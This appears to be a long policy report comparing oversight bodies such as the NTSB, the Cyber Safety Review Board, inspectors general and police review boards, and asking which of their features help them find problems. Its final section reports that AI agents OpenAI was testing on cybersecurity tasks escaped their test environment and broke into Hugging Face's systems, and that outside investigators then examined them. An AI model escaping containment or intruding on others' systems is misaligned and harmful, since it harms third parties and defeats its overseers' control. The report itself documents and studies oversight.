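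But the inquiry took more than four years, and the Congressional Research Service notes that weighing the parties' rival theories can prolong an investigation. The case also doesn't resolve RAND's main worry. Everyone could read and rebut Boeing's argument about the pilots, but it is much harder to notice when a company's engineer, asked which components are worth testing, leaves one out. The rule that only NTSB staff do the analysis doesn't help if the evidence never reaches them. RAND's remedy addresses this directly, if the board can find outsiders who know enough about the aircraft to ask for the missing test.

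### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to investigate major computer security failures, modeling it on the NTSB. Its structure gave little reason to expect much from it, because it had no subpoena power and all 15 members had other jobs, some in government and some at technology companies. The order directed it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had entered several federal agencies, but ProPublica reported in 2024 that the board had never investigated that attack. It first studied a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and then a hacking group called Lapsus$.

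Witnesses criticized the Cyber Safety Review Board at a Senate hearing in January 2024 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, compared the board to having the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Air Lines executive investigate plane crashes. She complained that the board's first two reports reached bland conclusions that everyone could agree on.

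Three months later the board published a severe report on Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government had read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. They forged logins with a stolen Microsoft signing key that the company should have retired in 2021. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, had made a series of avoidable errors, and needed to overhaul its security culture.

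The board also found that Microsoft had left a doubtful public explanation uncorrected. In September 2023 the company published its theory that hackers found the key in data saved after a system crash. By November it had told the board it had no evidence that this data contained the key. It corrected the public account only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would.

Several things probably made up for the missing subpoena. Microsoft had good reason to cooperate, and did, because the US government was both a victim of the attack and one of Microsoft's largest customers. The board also had evidence from other sources. The State Department had discovered the intrusion in its own activity logs, which were of a more detailed type that it paid extra for. Other cloud companies could describe how they protected their keys, which gave the board a standard for judging Microsoft's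 practices. The deputy chair, a Google executive, recused herself from the review because Google competes with Microsoft.

The board could not find out how the hackers had obtained the key, and neither could Microsoft, which had not kept logs for long enough. A subpoena would not have produced those logs, just as it would not have helped the NTSB find Boeing's missing repair record. It might have helped if there had been less outside evidence. For example, if the intruders had touched only Microsoft's own systems, the company could have kept the failure quiet or answered questions selectively.

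The Department of Homeland Security had asked Congress to give the board subpoena power. Even Wheeler opposed this while executives still sat on the board, because they could have used the power against competitors. She wanted a separate agency with full-time investigators, which could then be given subpoena power. John Miller, who represented technology companies at the hearing, thought subpoenas would make firms treat the government as an adversary. He also asked for a rule to keep information they gave the board out of lawsuits and regulatory cases, much as the law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of court. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, replied that subpoenas are a routine tool in complex investigations and need not lead to punishment. The NTSB's record supports Herr, since airlines and manufacturers keep lending it engineers even though it can subpoena them.

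Congress had not acted by 20 January 2025, when President Trump returned to office. That day, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. He said the aim was to stop the misuse of resources. At the time, the board was investigating how Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into American telephone companies. It had no permanent investigators to finish the inquiry.

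## Publishing findings and making someone answer them

An oversight body can find a problem without the public hearing of it or the organization involved having to respond. The Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings on Microsoft, but it lost its members before it could report on how the Salt Typhoon hackers got into telephone companies. Even if the members had already worked that out, no board remained to publish it.

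### Four separate powers

People often call an oversight body "public" or "confidential", as if publication were a single power. It involves at least four:

- Duty to publish: whether the findings must come out at all.
- Timing: who decides when they come out.
- Editorial control: how far the overseen organisation can delay, redact, change or veto a report about itself.
- Duty to answer: whether the recipient of a recommendation must accept or reject it, with reasons, by a deadline.

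A company can let an oversight body publish its findings but still restrict when it does so. Axon's ethics board published reports, but its members could not discuss a product until the company had made it public, so Axon decided when their criticism could appear. DeepMind Health's reviewers eventually had to give notice before publishing anything outside their annual review, which let the company prepare a reply but not stop the criticism.

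### Degrees of editorial control

The mildest form of editorial control is fact-checking, in which the organisation points out errors in a draft and the overseer decides whether to correct them. This usually improves a report, because one wrong date can give the organisation an excuse to dismiss the rest. But managers can also use the review to argue for gentler wording.

A right of reply lets an organisation add its own comments to a report without changing it. Since 2022, a company or charity named in an inspector general's audit or evaluation has had 30 days after publication to send a written response, which the inspector general must attach to the report. Under the U.S. Code, an organisation that refused to help with the report loses this right.

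Redaction for stated reasons goes further. The organisation or the overseer removes passages that fall into categories fixed in advance, such as trade secrets or military plans. How much this weakens a report depends on who applies the categories and whether anyone can check their decisions. IGs must send Congress an annex on significant findings from their audits of government contracts, mark every redaction in it, and send the complete version to several congressional committees within seven days. Under looser terms, a company could remove an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret, and readers might not know anything was missing.

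A veto lets the organisation suppress the whole report. The organisation may seldom have to use it, because authors who know about the veto have reason to remove the most damaging passages themselves.

An organisation can also have more control than the written rules give it. No statute let officials at Homeland Security edit their IG's reports, but a Senate subcommittee concluded that the acting IG, Charles Edwards, had altered or delayed some to suit them.

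### What each kind of body must publish

| | Duty to publish | Timing | Changes to the text | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Recommendations go online | Within three days of the final version reaching the agency head | Agency can comment; other laws keep some information secret | Agency head decides on audit recommendations within six months |
| NTSB | Facts, reports, recommendations and official replies | Board decides | Board votes on the text in public; companies can petition afterwards | Secretary of Transportation replies within 90 days |
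| IRB | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Researchers must satisfy the board before they start |
| Ethics council | Whatever the charter provides | Often the company | Whatever the charter provides | Whatever the charter provides |

Every April and October, an IG sends the agency head a report on the previous six months. The agency head has 30 days to forward it to Congress and can add comments, but has no statutory power to edit it. The agency head can also comment on an IG's urgent seven-day letter.

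This route through the agency puts IGs in an awkward position. Sherman Funk, a former State Department IG, called it "straddling a barbed wire fence" (Laguarda, 2021, *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight*). Funk told Congress that its members suspected IGs of selling out to managers, while managers suspected them of leaking to Congress.

Some reporting rules make it harder to drop an inquiry quietly. IGs must describe to Congress any audit, inspection or evaluation that they closed without telling the public. If an IG loses the post, the acting replacement must give congressional committees a list of the work in progress within 15 days. A committee can then ask what happened to an investigation, even if the new IG would prefer not to pursue it. These rules do not override secrecy laws, and an IG may not reveal a whistleblower's identity to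 Congress or the public without that person's consent.

The NTSB publishes more of its evidence. It places the facts it gathers in a public docket, leaving out some commercial secrets, and anyone can submit an analysis of them. Its staff then present a draft report at a public meeting, where the board members debate the findings and vote. Hart notes that members can file dissenting opinions. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company that disagrees with the report can petition the board to reconsider, but only after the board has adopted it.

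IRBs normally deliberate in private. The public learned how Coast IRB had judged a fictitious device only because GAO investigators had submitted it as a test. If boards had to publish their reasons, a surgeon elsewhere might notice a mistaken judgment before the first operation. But publication would expose research ideas to competitors and could identify patients, so a summary might be more practical than full minutes.

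### Published audits in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place, checking accounts, inspecting building works and listening to residents' complaints. The government posted a summary online and sent it to the media. In one town in Bahia, the auditors found that the municipality had paid 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million. The contractor had given the mayor's family an apartment.

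The lottery made it possible to measure how voters reacted to the audит results. Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for a second term in October 2004. The government audited 205 of them before the election and the other 168 afterwards, so voters in the second group didn't have the results when they voted. Because the later audits measured corruption in that group too, the researchers could compare mayors who had the same number of violations, such as rigged contracts or missing money, but whose results came out at different times.

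On average, audits before the election made no statistically significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election, but they had opposite effects on honest and corrupt mayors. When auditors reported two violations, the chance of re-election fell by 7 percentage points, or 17 per cent. When they reported three, it fell by almost 14 points. Voters seem to have assumed that their mayor was somewhat corrupt and punished only mayors who turned out worse than expected.

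The effects were larger in places with local radio. With one station, two violations reduced a mayor's chances of re-election by 11 percentage points, while an audit that found no corruption raised them by 17. Radio stations were not randomly assigned, so towns with stations may have differed in other ways, although the result held after adjusting for education, income and several other differences.

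Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, later tested whether mayors behaved better after an audit. The lotteries continued for years and selected some municipalities more than once, so the researchers could compare places facing their first audit with places the government had already audited. Corruption was 8 per cent lower in the previously audited places. A past audit also made later legal action, such as a police raid or a conviction, 20 per cent more likely.

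The researchers then fitted a model of mayors' choices to the data to separate the possible reasons for the fall. Voters might have removed the worst mayors, or mayors might have feared losing votes or going to court. In the model, legal consequences accounted for 72 per cent of the fall. Avis and colleagues also simulated four policies. Raising the legal cost of corruption by 10 per cent reduced corruption by about 9.8 per cent. Making an audit 10 per cent more likely reduced it by 14.6 per cent among first-term mayors and 9.3 per cent among second-term ones. Changing candidates' education or occupations and telling everyone about audits in neighbouring municipalities both achieved much less. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how mayors judge the risk of another audit.

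Past audits did not reduce ordinary mismanagement, such as badly stored medical supplies. This fits the earlier point that deterrence works only on people who know they are doing something wrong. Deterrence may also wear off. Avis and colleagues cite research in Puerto Rico, where audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement had disappeared by later rounds.

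Both Brazilian studies measure what happened to mayors after an audit and how they behaved. They are only indirect evidence on whether publication helps an overseer find more problems, because the government published the results in both groups and there were no secret audits for comparison.

### Whether publication helps an overseer find more

Publishing findings should help an oversight body find problems for three main reasons. An auditor who signs a clean report risks embarrassment if the building later collapses, and the risk is greater when anyone can look up the signature. A mechanic who reads an account of a crash may recognise the faulty part and call the investigators. Outsiders can also catch errors. For example, a pilots' union can use the NTSB's docket to check whether a manufacturer's theory fits the flight data.

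However, people choose their words more carefully when they expect them to be published. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA until NASA offered to collect the reports and remove the names. Overseers may hold back too. A board that must debate in public may avoid speculation that would have led to a useful question, and investigators who expect the company's lawyers to challenge their report may prefer a conclusion that nobody will dispute.

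The Cyber Safety Review Board's reports provide a small test of the worry that publication makes findings milder. The board published its first two reports, which a witness had called bland, and also a severe one on Microsoft, so publication did not force it to be mild. But the first two had not required the board to criticise a large company in the way that the Microsoft inquiry did.

Whether publication increases the number of problems recorded depends on which effect is larger. If publication makes witnesses more guarded and the overseer learns of 20 per cent fewer problems, the share it records must rise by a quarter to break even (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). An overseer that already records 90 per cent of what it learns cannot do that, because it would have to record 112.5 per cent. One that records only 30 per cent, out of loyalty or fear, could easily gain more than it loses.

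An overseer can also publish its conclusions while protecting the people who supplied the evidence, as the IG rule on whistleblowers does. This should keep much of the benefit of publishing while deterring fewer people from speaking candidly. It works less well in a small team, where a manager may be able to guess which of four engineers described a missed test.

Reporting also takes time. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Oversight Matters* found that reports required by Congress take up a significant portion of IGs' resources, and urged Congress to review the requirements. If an auditor spends a month compiling tables that nobody reads, the duty to publish has probably reduced the number of problems the office finds.

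### Open recommendations

A recommendation is "open" until the agency has carried it out or the overseer has closed it for another reason. IGs must tell Congress about each earlier recommendation that the agency has not completed, and how much money completing it might save. For audits, the agency should finish the work it has agreed to within 12 months of the report. If it misses that deadline, the IG lists the item in every half-yearly report until the work is done. The statute provides no fine, so the main penalty is repeated publicity.

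Critics sometimes treat a large number of open recommendations as proof that agencies ignore their IGs. But the number also depends on how many recommendations the IG makes. In a steady state,

open recommendations = recommendations issued per year × average years to close one

An inspector general who issues 200 recommendations a year to an agency that takes 18 months to carry out each one will have about 300 open at any time, even if the agency eventually carries out all of them. If the inspector general gets better at finding problems and issues 400 a year, the number open will rise to about 600 even though the agency is no slower. A long list of open recommendations can therefore result from good detection, slow action by the agency, or both.

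The age of each recommendation and the agency's reason for not acting are more informative. An agency that hasn't installed new accounting software six months after being asked may be on schedule, but it is hard to excuse one that still hasn't locked a medicine cabinet after six years. The Bipartisan Policy Center thought Congress could make better use of IGs' work to press agencies to act.

Congress has imposed a stricter duty on the heads of five bodies, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. When their IG identifies a deficiency, they must either act to correct it or certify to both houses that no action is necessary. A head who wrongly certifies this will find it harder to blame a backlog for the failure to act.

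### The collision near Washington

The Secretary of Transportation must also reply to the NTSB's recommendations, within 90 days. The Secretary can accept a recommendation in part, and the U.S. Code requires a timetable for anything the department promises to do. Not every recipient has this duty. In its general advice to recipients, *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the board asks for an answer within 90 days, in a request that begins "Please respond".

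In January 2025 a regional airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the NTSB concluded that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and had failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a midair collision there. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* lists the FAA's failure to implement earlier collision-avoidance recommendations among the contributing factors.

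The board has long recommended ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots of a collision. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, said it could have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. She asked "how many more decades" would pass before the board no longer had to repeat the recommendation after a tragedy (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

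The board had identified the danger and published a remedy, so better detection would not have solved this part of the problem. The case does not show how often ignored recommendations lead to deaths. Accident reports leave out the collisions that agencies prevented by adopting recommendations.

The FAA can also have good reasons to refuse. The Congressional Research Service points out that the NTSB does not weigh costs against benefits when it makes recommendations. A regulator has to, because money spent on one device can't be spent on another. If the FAA had to obey every recommendation, the board would in effect write safety rules, and would later have to investigate crashes its own rules had helped cause. Requiring the FAA only to respond avoids this and still makes it explain its decisions.

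After the collision, the NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. It posted the FAA's replies on its website on 18 May 2026. The FAA said it had fully addressed seven recommendations and would deal with more than half by the end of 2027, but The Air Current, an aviation news service, found some of the replies vague. In September the NTSB classed the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 recommendations as unacceptable. It uses that label when an agency disagrees with a recommendation, proposes an alternative that the board thinks will not work, or takes too long. The FAA had not said whether it would write a rule requiring ADS-B In.

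The FAA did act on other points. It restricted helicopter traffic near the airport in the month of the crash, and its *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* reports that the agency immediately addressed two urgent recommendations from March 2025. By September 2026 it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and was working on six more.

In July 2026 the department replaced its 1994 instructions for handling NTSB recommendations. The new order (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) requires the department's agencies to meet NTSB representatives at least once a quarter, report serious disagreements to the department's leaders, and reply to urgent recommendations within 30 days. It requires officials to "identify barriers" to adopting a recommendation, whereas the statute refers to refusing one. Officials must still explain those barriers, but the softer wording could make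 it harder for readers to tell whether an agency has decided not to act or hopes to overcome a difficulty.

Congress can turn a recommendation into a legal requirement, and the board has lobbied it to do so. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) wrote to House committee leaders that the proposed ALERT Act would leave out many of the board's recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In. The Senate had unanimously passed a rival bill, the ROTOR Act, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure in the House. In April the House passed a broad aviation safety bill by 396 votes to 10. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Reuters in July that his agency could move forward on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. When Congress left for its August recess, the NTSB urged members to settle their differences in time for a September vote, but they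 had not passed a final bill by the middle of that month.

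## Which features predict findings

There is only one NTSB, so nobody can check how it would have done without subpoenas or with half the staff. Police oversight is easier to compare because more than 160 American jurisdictions have a civilian oversight board, a body of people outside the police that examines complaints against officers. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Civilian Oversight* describes a survey of 97 such boards. About 35 per cent investigated complaints themselves, 40 per cent reviewed finished police investigations, and 25 per cent looked for patterns across many cases. Few boards can punish anyone. Of those attached to the 50 largest police agencies, six had some power over discipline.

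### Police complaints in eight cities

*Citizen Complaints Against the Police* (Terrill and Ingram, 2015) provides the most direct evidence on findings. It covers 5,563 allegations from eight cities, over two years in each city between 2004 and 2008. Investigators sustained 10.9 per cent of the allegations, meaning that they concluded the officer had done wrong, but only 1.9 per cent of allegations of improper force.

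The odds in the last column are the chance that investigators sustain an allegation divided by the chance that they don't, adjusted for the type of allegation.

| Who handled complaints | Cities | Share sustained | Odds compared with internal affairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal affairs, the police unit that investigates officers | Columbus, Fort Wayne | 11.8% | |
| Internal affairs or the officer's commanders | Colorado Springs | 10.0% | No significant difference |
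| The same, with a citizen board reviewing the outcome | St. Petersburg, Knoxville, Charlotte | 18.6% | 78% higher |
| The same, with an independent office receiving and sorting complaints | Portland | 2.2% | 80% lower |
| Internal affairs, with an independent office investigating most cases | Albuquerque | 16.5% | No significant difference |

Oddly, boards that only reviewed finished cases were associated with more findings, while an office that did its own investigations made no clear difference. Terrill and Ingram suggest that police investigators may take more care when they know outsiders will check their decisions. They also found that an officer's own commanders had 39 per cent lower odds of sustaining an allegation than internal affairs did, perhaps because the commanders were too close to the people they were judging.

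The study has thousands of allegations but only eight cities, and cities can differ in many ways besides their oversight boards. St. Petersburg supplied half of the sustained allegations in the citizen-review group. Knoxville and Charlotte together sustained 13.5 per cent of allegations, not far above the cities with internal affairs alone, although the gap widens after adjusting for the type of allegation and who investigated it. Many cases in Portland were still pending and are excluded from the odds, but one unusual city is still a poor basis for judging every office that sorts complaints.

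A high share of sustained complaints could also mean worse policing, or fewer weak complaints. An earlier national analysis cited by Terrill and Ingram found that police departments with review boards sustained 6 per cent of complaints about force, compared with 11 per cent elsewhere. A board that makes it easier to complain will probably attract more complaints that nobody can prove, and the share sustained will fall even if the number of findings rises.

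### Whether boards change police conduct

Other research looks at how police behave after a city creates a board, which is a less direct measure of whether boards find problems. In *The Democratic Deficit in American Policing*, Krishnamurthy (2023) used data on 242 cities from 1980 to 2020, with figures on killings from 2000 onwards. He matched each city that created a board with up to 20 similar cities without one yet, and compared changes over the next five years. He found no detectable effect on police killings or on the share of homicides the police solved. Low-level arrests fell by about 9 per cent, but chance could explain the drop. Low-level arrests of Black residents fell in the first year, then returned to their earlier level.

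In *The Effect of Civilian Oversight on Police Organizational Performance*, Kim (2022) also compared matched police agencies. The only significant difference was in the share of crimes solved, which was 2.71 percentage points lower in agencies with civilian oversight.

Krishnamurthy blames weak powers for the lack of results. Only about a tenth of the boards in his data could discipline officers, and a 2016 federal survey found that 64 per cent of boards lacked subpoena power. But he estimated the average effect of creating a board, so his results can't show whether stronger boards do better.

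Mir Usman Ali and his co-authors compared police oversight boards by their powers. *Examining the Accountability-Performance Link* (Ali and Nicholson-Crotty, 2020) found that boards with broad authority were associated with less violent crime and fewer killings of police officers, while boards with narrow authority were associated with more violent crime. An earlier study examined racial disparities in 80 jurisdictions. According to *Studying Citizen Oversight of Police*, a summary of Ali's work by his university, UMBC, boards that investigated complaints and could recommend discipline were associated with smaller disparities in both disorderly-conduct arrests and killings by police. Boards that monitored trends were associated with smaller disparities in arrests only. Oversight reduced disparities only where the board had both broad authority and lasting support in staff and money.

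These results suggest that strong powers help, but the Council on Criminal Justice points out that neither study controlled for other reforms over the same years. A city that gave its board more authority may also have retrained its officers. None of the studies separates the effect of subpoena power from the effects of the other powers that tend to come with it.

### Ten bodies compared

The table compares oversight bodies from different fields. Each feature scores 1 if the overseen organisation has no control over it, ½ if it has partial control, and 0 if it has full control. Access scores 1 if the body has a legal right to the evidence, ½ if the organisation voluntarily gave access to its files or staff, and 0 if the body worked from whatever it received. The scores are based on the written terms, and terms that were not announced count as 0.

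| Body and case | Appointment | Closure | Money | Access | Publication | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department IG, Carter Page applications | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Found up to 17 significant errors and omissions in an application |
| NTSB, door plug | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Found missing bolts and weak FAA audits |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 4½ | Found avoidable security errors |
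| Homeland Security IG under Charles Edwards | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4½ | Altered or delayed reports |
| Surveillance court, Page applications | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 3½ | Approved all four |
| Columbia board, revised charter | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 2 | Found the cause and NASA's management faults |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 2 | Found mostly minor security weaknesses |
| Coast IRB, fictitious device | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Approved a dangerous study |
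| Axon's ethics board | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1½ | Found face recognition too unreliable for body cameras |
| Google's council | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never met |

Edwards gets only half a point for appointment because he was an acting IG who wanted the permanent job, and agency heads routinely get to vet candidates for it.

The five bodies that found serious problems (the Justice Department's IG, the NTSB, the Cyber Safety Review Board, the Columbia board and Axon's board) average 3.6 points, and the other five average 2.4. With only ten hand-picked cases, this gap is weak evidence that higher totals predict findings. The total is also a poor predictor for any single body, since the Columbia board and Coast IRB have the same total but only the Columbia board found serious problems.

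All five successful bodies had at least some access beyond what the organisation chose to send, while three of the other five had none. Two of the successful bodies, Columbia's and Axon's, had no protection from closure and depended for money on the organisations they oversaw. All five could publish at least part of their work, but that pattern may not be real, because outsiders seldom hear about serious findings that are not published.

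Comparing the NTSB with Google's council is only suggestive, because a plane crash and a product plan have so little in common. Comparing the surveillance court with the Justice Department's IG is more informative, because both examined the same four applications but only the IG had the underlying files. The IG also had more time, and knew by then that the case was controversial. In GAO's test, three IRBs reviewed the same study and still reached different decisions. The quality of the people therefore matters a good deal, even between bodies with the same structure.

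### Links in a chain

To uncover a problem, an overseer has to see it, recognise it as a problem, report it and survive reporting it. Suppose each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, provided the earlier ones have. All four then succeed 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If one step succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, the figure drops to 7 per cent (0.9³ × 0.1), whichever step it is.

On a rival view, features add up, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. If success were the average of the four scores, one weak step would lower it only from 90 to 70 per cent. In the chain, improving the weak step from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the result, while improving a strong one from 0.9 to 1 raises it by about a ninth. But if features add up, the same improvement helps equally at any step, so a legislature should make whichever is cheapest.

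Survival differs a little from the other steps, because a body that closes after its first finding has still made that finding. If a body survives each finding with probability *s*, it makes 1 / (1 − *s*) findings on average before it closes, which is 10 when *s* is 0.9 and about 1.1 when *s* is 0.1. Protection from closure therefore matters most for a body that is meant to last.

An overseer can lose public trust by contradicting the people in charge. In *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) asked 2,503 American adults to read about an investigation of a police officer. When a review board disagreed with the police chief, readers trusted the chief less, by 0.35 to 0.41 points on a five-point scale, and on average they trusted the board less too. A chief who understands this has a reason to oppose a board that might disagree. Police oversight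 bodies can also fail for lack of resources, which Fairley (2024), in *The Impact of Civilian Investigative Agency Resources*, describes as historically an important and perhaps the decisive cause.

Ali found that boards needed both authority and resources, which fits the chain. If the features simply added up, either alone should bring some benefit. The steps can also strengthen one another. In a survey experiment with 1,537 Chicago residents, Krishnamurthy found that people were more willing to report misconduct to a proposed board if it was elected and could discipline officers. The power to discipline seems to matter only after a finding, but it may also bring in the complaints that lead to findings. The survey measured stated intentions, though, which people do not always act on.

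Some bodies with few formal powers had substitutes that did the same job as the powers they lacked. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena, but the State Department's logs helped it see the problem. NASA wrote the Columbia board's charter, but pressure from Congress gave the board room to criticise NASA and helped it say what it had found. These cases therefore give less support than they first seem to for the idea that the features of an oversight body simply add up.

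The two views may therefore both be right, at different levels. Within a step, one source of strength can replace another. Two independent sources that would each reveal half of the problems would together reveal 75 per cent. But extra strength at one step does little to make up for weakness at another. The citizen-review cities in Terrill and Ingram's study may be an example, if police investigators knew enough to see misconduct and the prospect of outside review made them more willing to record it.

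This combined theory can be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact, because it is easy to name a weak link after a failure or find something that must have filled the gap after a success. In a fair test, researchers would score each step for a group of new bodies before seeing what those bodies found.

### The Homeland Security inspector general

Joseph Cuffari became inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security in July 2019, after the Senate confirmed him. His office scores 5 out of 5 by the rule in the table, and it had hundreds of staff.

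In July 2022 Cuffari told Congress that the Secret Service, part of the department, had erased many text messages from 5 and 6 January 2021, the day before and the day of the attack on the Capitol. He said it erased them after his office asked for the agency's communications. The Secret Service replied that it had lost data while resetting its phones under an existing plan, and denied any bad intent.

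Two House committee chairs then released evidence that Cuffari's staff had known about the missing messages since May 2021. That July, one of his deputies had told the department that the office no longer wanted them, and the office did not ask again until December. It delayed even though it had the legal power to act sooner by sending an urgent seven-day letter. Nobody knows whether a specialist could have recovered the messages if the office had acted at once.

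Cuffari had also rejected his staff's proposal to investigate the Secret Service's role in clearing protesters from Lafayette Square, next to the White House, in June 2020. His office said it didn't have the resources to pursue every proposal. That is true of any IG, and an outsider can't easily tell whether an IG who declines a case is setting sensible priorities or avoiding the subject.

In 2024 CIGIE's committee for investigating IGs concluded that Cuffari had committed serious misconduct. It found that he had misled the Senate during his confirmation about an earlier inquiry into his conduct, and had spent about $1.4 million of public money on a law firm's investigation of former senior colleagues he was in conflict with. Cuffari denied wrongdoing. The committee recommended discipline, up to removal. President Biden left him in office, and he was one of the two cabinet-level IGs President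 Trump did not dismiss in January 2025.

In March 2022 Cuffari's office urged the immigration service to move every detainee out of a detention centre in Torrance County, New Mexico, because conditions there were unsafe. His auditors and inspectors could evidently see and report serious problems. The complaints about Cuffari mostly concern which inquiries he allowed and how he handled bad news, so the third step was probably the weak one.

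If features add up, it is hard to explain why an office with every formal power performed so unevenly. The chain explains it better, but only if it includes the willingness of the person in charge, which the table does not measure. Formal independence can make this problem worse, because rules that stop a department from dismissing a brave IG also protect a bad one. In this case, only the president could act, and the president chose not to.

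Other IG offices have had very different results under the same law. *Watching the Watchdogs*, from POGO, a group that campaigns for stronger government oversight, describes an acting IG at the State Department who wrote to a senior official there, "Shall I just call off the inspection or shall I call off the audit?" At the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, the IG exposed a Las Vegas conference that had cost more than $800,000. Several people lost their jobs or resigned, the agency cancelled 47 conferences, and employees began sending the IG more tips.

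POGO attributes many of the failures to acting IGs who were trying to win the permanent job. Edwards fits this pattern, but POGO also criticises a permanent IG at the Commerce Department, and Cuffari was permanent too. A secure appointment therefore removes only one reason for timidity.

### Powers as a sign of political will

Nearly all of these comparisons are doubtful because legislatures grant strong powers where they already want someone to find problems. Officials in those places may also answer the overseer's letters, protect whistleblowers and punish offenders. The overseer would find more there even if its subpoena power did nothing, so the power might be a sign of political will and have little effect of its own.

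Evidence from police boards partly supports the objection. Krishnamurthy suggests that politicians may create weak boards to satisfy reformers without giving up control of the police. In Newark, New Jersey, the police union sued to block a board with subpoena power. A city that wins such a fight probably differs from one that never tries to create a strong board.

The bias can also make boards look less effective than they are, if the cities with the worst police departments are the most likely to create them. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, nearly eight in ten of the 97 boards in the survey were created after a local crisis over excessive force or racial bias. Matching similar cities helps, but it can't fully account for a scandal that both leads a city to create a board and changes the police.

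The objection does not apply where treatments were assigned randomly or almost randomly, as in the Gujarat experiment and Brazil's audit lottery.

*Strengthening police oversight* (Jordan and Kim, 2025) studied complaints that Chicago assigned almost at random to supervising investigators. Some supervisors were more likely than others to obtain the sworn affidavits that substantiate a complaint, and so opened more investigations. Officers whose cases went to these supervisors received fewer new complaints in the first three months. They also made more arrests before a police scandal, but fewer after it. The supervisors all worked for the same city under the same rules, so political will cannot explain the differences. The study is strong evidence that diligent investigators matter, but it did not test whether giving them subpoena power would help.

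*Going the Extra Mile* (2025) also uses distance. People who complained about the Chicago police had to sign an affidavit, and they were less likely to make the trip to sign it when the incident had happened far from the oversight office. Complaints from farther away were more likely to succeed, though the result was significant only in Black residential areas. One explanation is that only people with strong cases thought the trip worthwhile. Neighbourhoods far from the office may differ in other ways, but they all had the same overseer with the same powers. The overseer saw less misconduct in some of them partly because complainants had to travel farther.

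Another problem with the objection is that a law can help an overseer after the people who passed it have lost interest or left office, even if it began only as a sign of political will. Congress gave the NTSB its independence in 1974 because of a particular series of failures, and the board could still use its powers on Boeing half a century later. The dismissals of 2025 show that this protection has limits.

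### A ranking of the features

This order reflects how confident one can be that each feature, taken separately, leads an overseer to find more:

1. Who chooses and pays the reviewer. The evidence is strong, because the Gujarat experiment was randomised and measured detection directly, though the reform changed several things at once.
2. Access to original evidence. The evidence is moderate. The Page applications, the Chicago complaints and the cases in the table all point the same way, though none of them is a randomised test.
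3. Staff and budget. The evidence is moderate to weak. Ali's studies and the IG figures suggest that resources help, but doubling random inspections in Gujarat achieved little.
4. Appointment and removal. The evidence is suggestive, since the IG offices that researchers have compared differ in much else, and Cuffari shows that a secure appointment is not enough.
5. Publication and a duty to answer. The evidence on detection is weak. Brazilian voters did punish mayors whose audits revealed corruption, but Nahra (2025), in *This Is What Transparency Looks Like*, found that opening New York police officers' disciplinary records did not reduce misconduct.
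6. Subpoena power. The evidence is weak, since no study separates it from other powers. The best argument for it is that companies cooperate more readily when refusal would probably fail.
7. Protection from closure. The evidence consists of case histories. Axon's board found problems without it, then lost the chance to find any more.

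## Oversight that AI companies have set up or allowed

Axon's ethics board could examine products only as long as Axon allowed it. Most outside reviews of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also depend on the developer's consent. The developer chooses the reviewers and negotiates what they may see and publish. The best-documented example is an inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

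### The inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week later.

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

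- Time: two days planned, and six in the end, after OpenAI invited the investigators back twice.
- Period: 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records they saw date from 7 July or later.
- Questions: seven, agreed beforehand, mostly about what the agents did and why.
- Staff: nine researchers, whom the investigators questioned in some depth.
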